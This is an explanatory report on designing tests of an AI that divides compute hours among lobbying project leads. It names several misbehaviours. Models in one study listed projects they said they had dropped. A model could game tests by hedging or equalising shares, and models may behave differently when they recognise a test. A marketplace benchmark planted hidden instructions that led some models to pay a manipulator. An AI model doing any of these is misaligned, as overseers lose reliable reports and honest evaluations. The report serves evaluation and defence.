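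A test could start from the experiment with human referees in *An experimental investigation of lobbying and bribes* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2025), which analysed 416 people in pairs. One member of each pair, the worker, had five minutes to make words from the letters "aabbells". The other, the referee, judged whether the words were worth at least 200 points, which earned the worker a bonus. In some sessions the worker could chat with the referee before and during the judging. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could tell which bonuses were undeserved. Workers who had missed the target got the bonus in 37 per cent of cases when they could chat and 21 per cent when they couldn't.

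Among people who fell short, chatting did not weaken the link between performance and reward, so those who came closest still had the best chance of a bonus. Bribes weakened that link but did not increase the number of undeserved bonuses. A test of an allocator should therefore record how closely shares follow merit as well as how much a lobbyist gains.

To adapt this to the institute, researchers could put participants in groups of four and give each one a project with its own logs. The researchers would set the value of extra hours for each project, so they could compute the best division. Each participant would earn money for every hour the AI gave her project. In each of ten rounds, she would have ten minutes to divide between writing to the AI and a dull paid task, such as copying numbers. The software would record the time she spent on each.

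Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, built a laboratory firm because people in real firms tend to hide their attempts to influence managers. Three employees could work, browse the internet or, in some sessions, spend time making their output look better to a manager. When the manager set pay, the firm produced less if employees could inflate their results this way. Equal pay worked better than the manager's discretion when employees could inflate their results, and worse when they couldn't. Some did so even when pay was equal and they had no money to gain, perhaps because they cared how the manager saw them.

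The study of the AI allocator should thus include groups in which every project gets a quarter of the hours. Suppose the best division would create $10 of value, the AI's division creates $9.50, and equal shares create $8. The four participants could also earn $8 between them from the paid task, but if they spend a quarter of their time lobbying the AI, they earn only $6. With equal shares they have no reason to lobby, so they earn the full $8. The total is then $15.50 with the AI and $16 with equal shares, so the group does worse with the AI even though the AI divides the hours better.

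Researchers could use the same data to estimate *r*, the allocator's responsiveness to effort in that formula. They would give two participants equally good projects but allow one of them, chosen at random, twice as long to write. If she writes for twice as long as the other and is allocated 60 hours to the other's 50, then 2 to the power *r* equals 60/50, so *r* is about 0.26. With four equal claimants, the formula predicts that they will together spend about a fifth of the prize's value on lobbying. The extra time is assigned at random because participants who chose to write for longer might also have better projects.

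The test needs several rounds to show whether people learn to exploit the AI. Each round should use new projects and show participants what everyone received last time. If lobbying earns more in round ten than in round one, people have found a tactic that works. Moving them to a different model for a last round would show whether the tactic works there too. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 234 people played a repeated game of cooperation, some with another person and some with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. In some versions, they could talk to their partner before every round.

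Such studies lose many participants. Participants in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) earned $15 an hour, plus $1 each time they persuaded somebody, but completed an average of 2.7 of their five planned trials, partly because of dropouts and trouble matching them with partners. If each participant has a 90 per cent chance of finishing, all four members of a group will finish only 66 per cent of the time.

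### Benchmarks with a known best answer

The institute could borrow parts of some existing benchmarks. In Magentic Marketplace, some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wants particular items and amenities, such as empanadas and free parking. A purchase is scored as its value to the customer minus its price. That value is a fixed amount if the purchase meets all of the customer's needs and zero if it doesn't. The researchers can therefore calculate the best possible total for the whole market and compare the agents' results with it.

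When each agent saw only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that optimum. Longer lists from an ordinary search reduced the customers' total benefit. Going from 3 results to 100 lowered it by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests testing an allocator with 40 claimants as well as 4 before letting it serve a whole institute.

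Bansal and colleagues also planted manipulative text in some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals' hygiene, and instructions addressed to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of it. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the manipulator when the text contained hidden instructions. The current models are more than a year newer, so these results are of little use in deciding which one to buy, but the texts would be easy to adapt into research proposals. In the benchmark, unlike in the institute's problem, the customer's agent chooses a seller instead of dividing a fixed supply, and nobody in the market learns from earlier rounds.

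*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) comes closer to testing how a model divides a budget. It uses participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects a city should pay for. The researchers took 24 real votes, each with about 75 voters, 10 or 20 projects and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000, and asked three open models to choose the projects. They compared the models' choices with those of a simple algorithm that keeps buying the project with the most support per dollar until the money runs out. The algorithm's result is within one project of the best possible.

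On average, the models achieved 67 to 70 per cent of the algorithm's total, and 20 to 28 per cent of their answers broke the budget or the required format. One model calculated a cost of about $816,000 for its five projects, wrote that it would drop two, and then listed all five anyway. In another case, it spent only $137,000 of $500,000. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, an institute has little reason to use a language model for sums that a few lines of software can do exactly.

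In the experiment, the models also chose projects without seeing any votes, using only the voters' age, sex and education. They scored 68 per cent this way, against 67 per cent when they had the votes as numbers. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer what people want. It could equally mean that the models made poor use of the votes, which would be a failure to respond to evidence. Changing the votes and checking whether the models chose different projects would help settle this.

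Nobody lobbies in the budgeting experiment. A director could add lobbying by having a resident plead for one project in a message with no new information. The best budget would stay the same, so any loss of value would measure the damage the plea did. Muses-Bench could separately test whether the allocator obeys the right people.

### Simulated claimants are too polite

Most tests of this kind use language models to play the people, because they cost little and can run for as long as needed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with one another scored 93. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at the start. When the assistant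 made a mistake, they changed course without complaint, while real people were more likely to push back.

This is a serious flaw in a test of resistance to pressure, since an allocator could pass only because the simulated leads didn't push very hard. A more capable model is not reliably a better simulator.

The choice of simulator also changes the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same assistant and changed only the model playing the customer, and the assistant's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 per cent. With real American users, the assistant completed 51 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulators also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A dialect test should therefore use requests from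 people who speak the dialect, since a model's imitation may miss the features that cause the assistant to fail.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI might treat the leads fairly only when it suspects that somebody is checking. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the newest model in each company's family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined also distinguished test prompts from real ones.

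An AI that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unprompted and act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same after saying they were being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. The size of this problem for allocators is unknown.

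A swap test can still miss the effect of style if the AI recognizes both versions as a test, because it may then treat both fairly. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognizable a test is alongside its results. The director could do better by building tests from real weeks' messages. When the leads' messages arrive, the software would make a copy with one feature changed, such as two names swapped, and have the AI allocate the hours for both versions. The software would use the allocation based on the original messages and discard the other. The altered copy should look no more like a test than the original does. The leads should know that the institute does this with their messages.

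### Training to the test

A developer that knows the test can train a model to pass it. The model might learn to ignore the exact compliments in the test while still being swayed by others. Training can also raise a model's score without improving its judgment. In an early attempt by Mohsin and colleagues, the model drifted towards short, noncommittal answers, which gave it little to contradict. They changed the training to prevent this and added a penalty for hedging. An allocator could similarly score well by moving every share towards 250 hours.

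Some of what a model learns carries over to kinds of pressure it did not meet in training. After the revised training, Mohsin and colleagues' models gave in less on a separate benchmark of such pressure, improving by up to 17 points. To tell real resistance from memorized answers, the director should keep part of her test suite secret, write new cases regularly and include tactics that her leads have recently tried.

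### No agreed right answer

There may be no correct way to divide hours between long-term and short-term work. Mohsin and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty by comparing each answer a model gives under pressure with its answer without pressure. The director can do the same, since praise shouldn't change the hours, whatever the right division is.

An AI that always gives Ana 400 hours regardless of style passes every style test, but cases with an uncontroversial answer can expose the problem. Four identical projects should each average about 250 hours over repeated runs. If two projects are identical except that one can use fewer hours, that project shouldn't get more. Formal definitions of fairness can help with harder cases, although *Fair Like Us?* notes that it is unclear which definitions language models apply. Where reasonable people would still disagree, the director has to state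 her priority and test whether the AI follows it.

### Watching the allocator at work

Tests before launch can't cover everything that leads will try, so the institute should keep records once the AI is in use. If those records show that leads who spend more time in contact with the AI get more hours, the correlation can easily mislead, because greater need causes both.

Suppose one of the four leads has a crash each week. She writes for 60 minutes and gets 310 hours, while the others write for 20 minutes and get 230 each. The AI may have given her the extra 80 hours only because of the crash, but the result looks the same as if each extra minute of writing had earned two hours.

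The correlation can also hide a real problem. If the lead with the crash is too busy repairing it to write much, an AI that rewards contact may give her 250 hours instead of the 310 she needs. Everyone then gets 250, and the records show no link between contact and hours, even though she lost 60 hours by writing less.

Comparing weeks in which the logs show similar needs would remove part of the confusion, but leads also know things that the logs don't contain. Having the software shuffle the order of the messages at random every week is more reliable. Need then can't determine who comes first, so a persistent advantage for the first position must come from the order. With one decision a week, this test is slow. If shares vary by 40 hours for other reasons, a year of data would reliably reveal only an advantage of about 16 hours or more. Testing with the altered copies is quicker, because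 it compares two allocations for the same week and the software can run each of them many times.

The director should rerun the whole suite whenever she changes the model or its instructions. She should also watch the total time that leads spend writing. If it rises from two hours a week to ten while crashes and deadlines are no more frequent, the leads probably believe that lobbying works. The institute loses the eight extra hours a week even if they are wrong.
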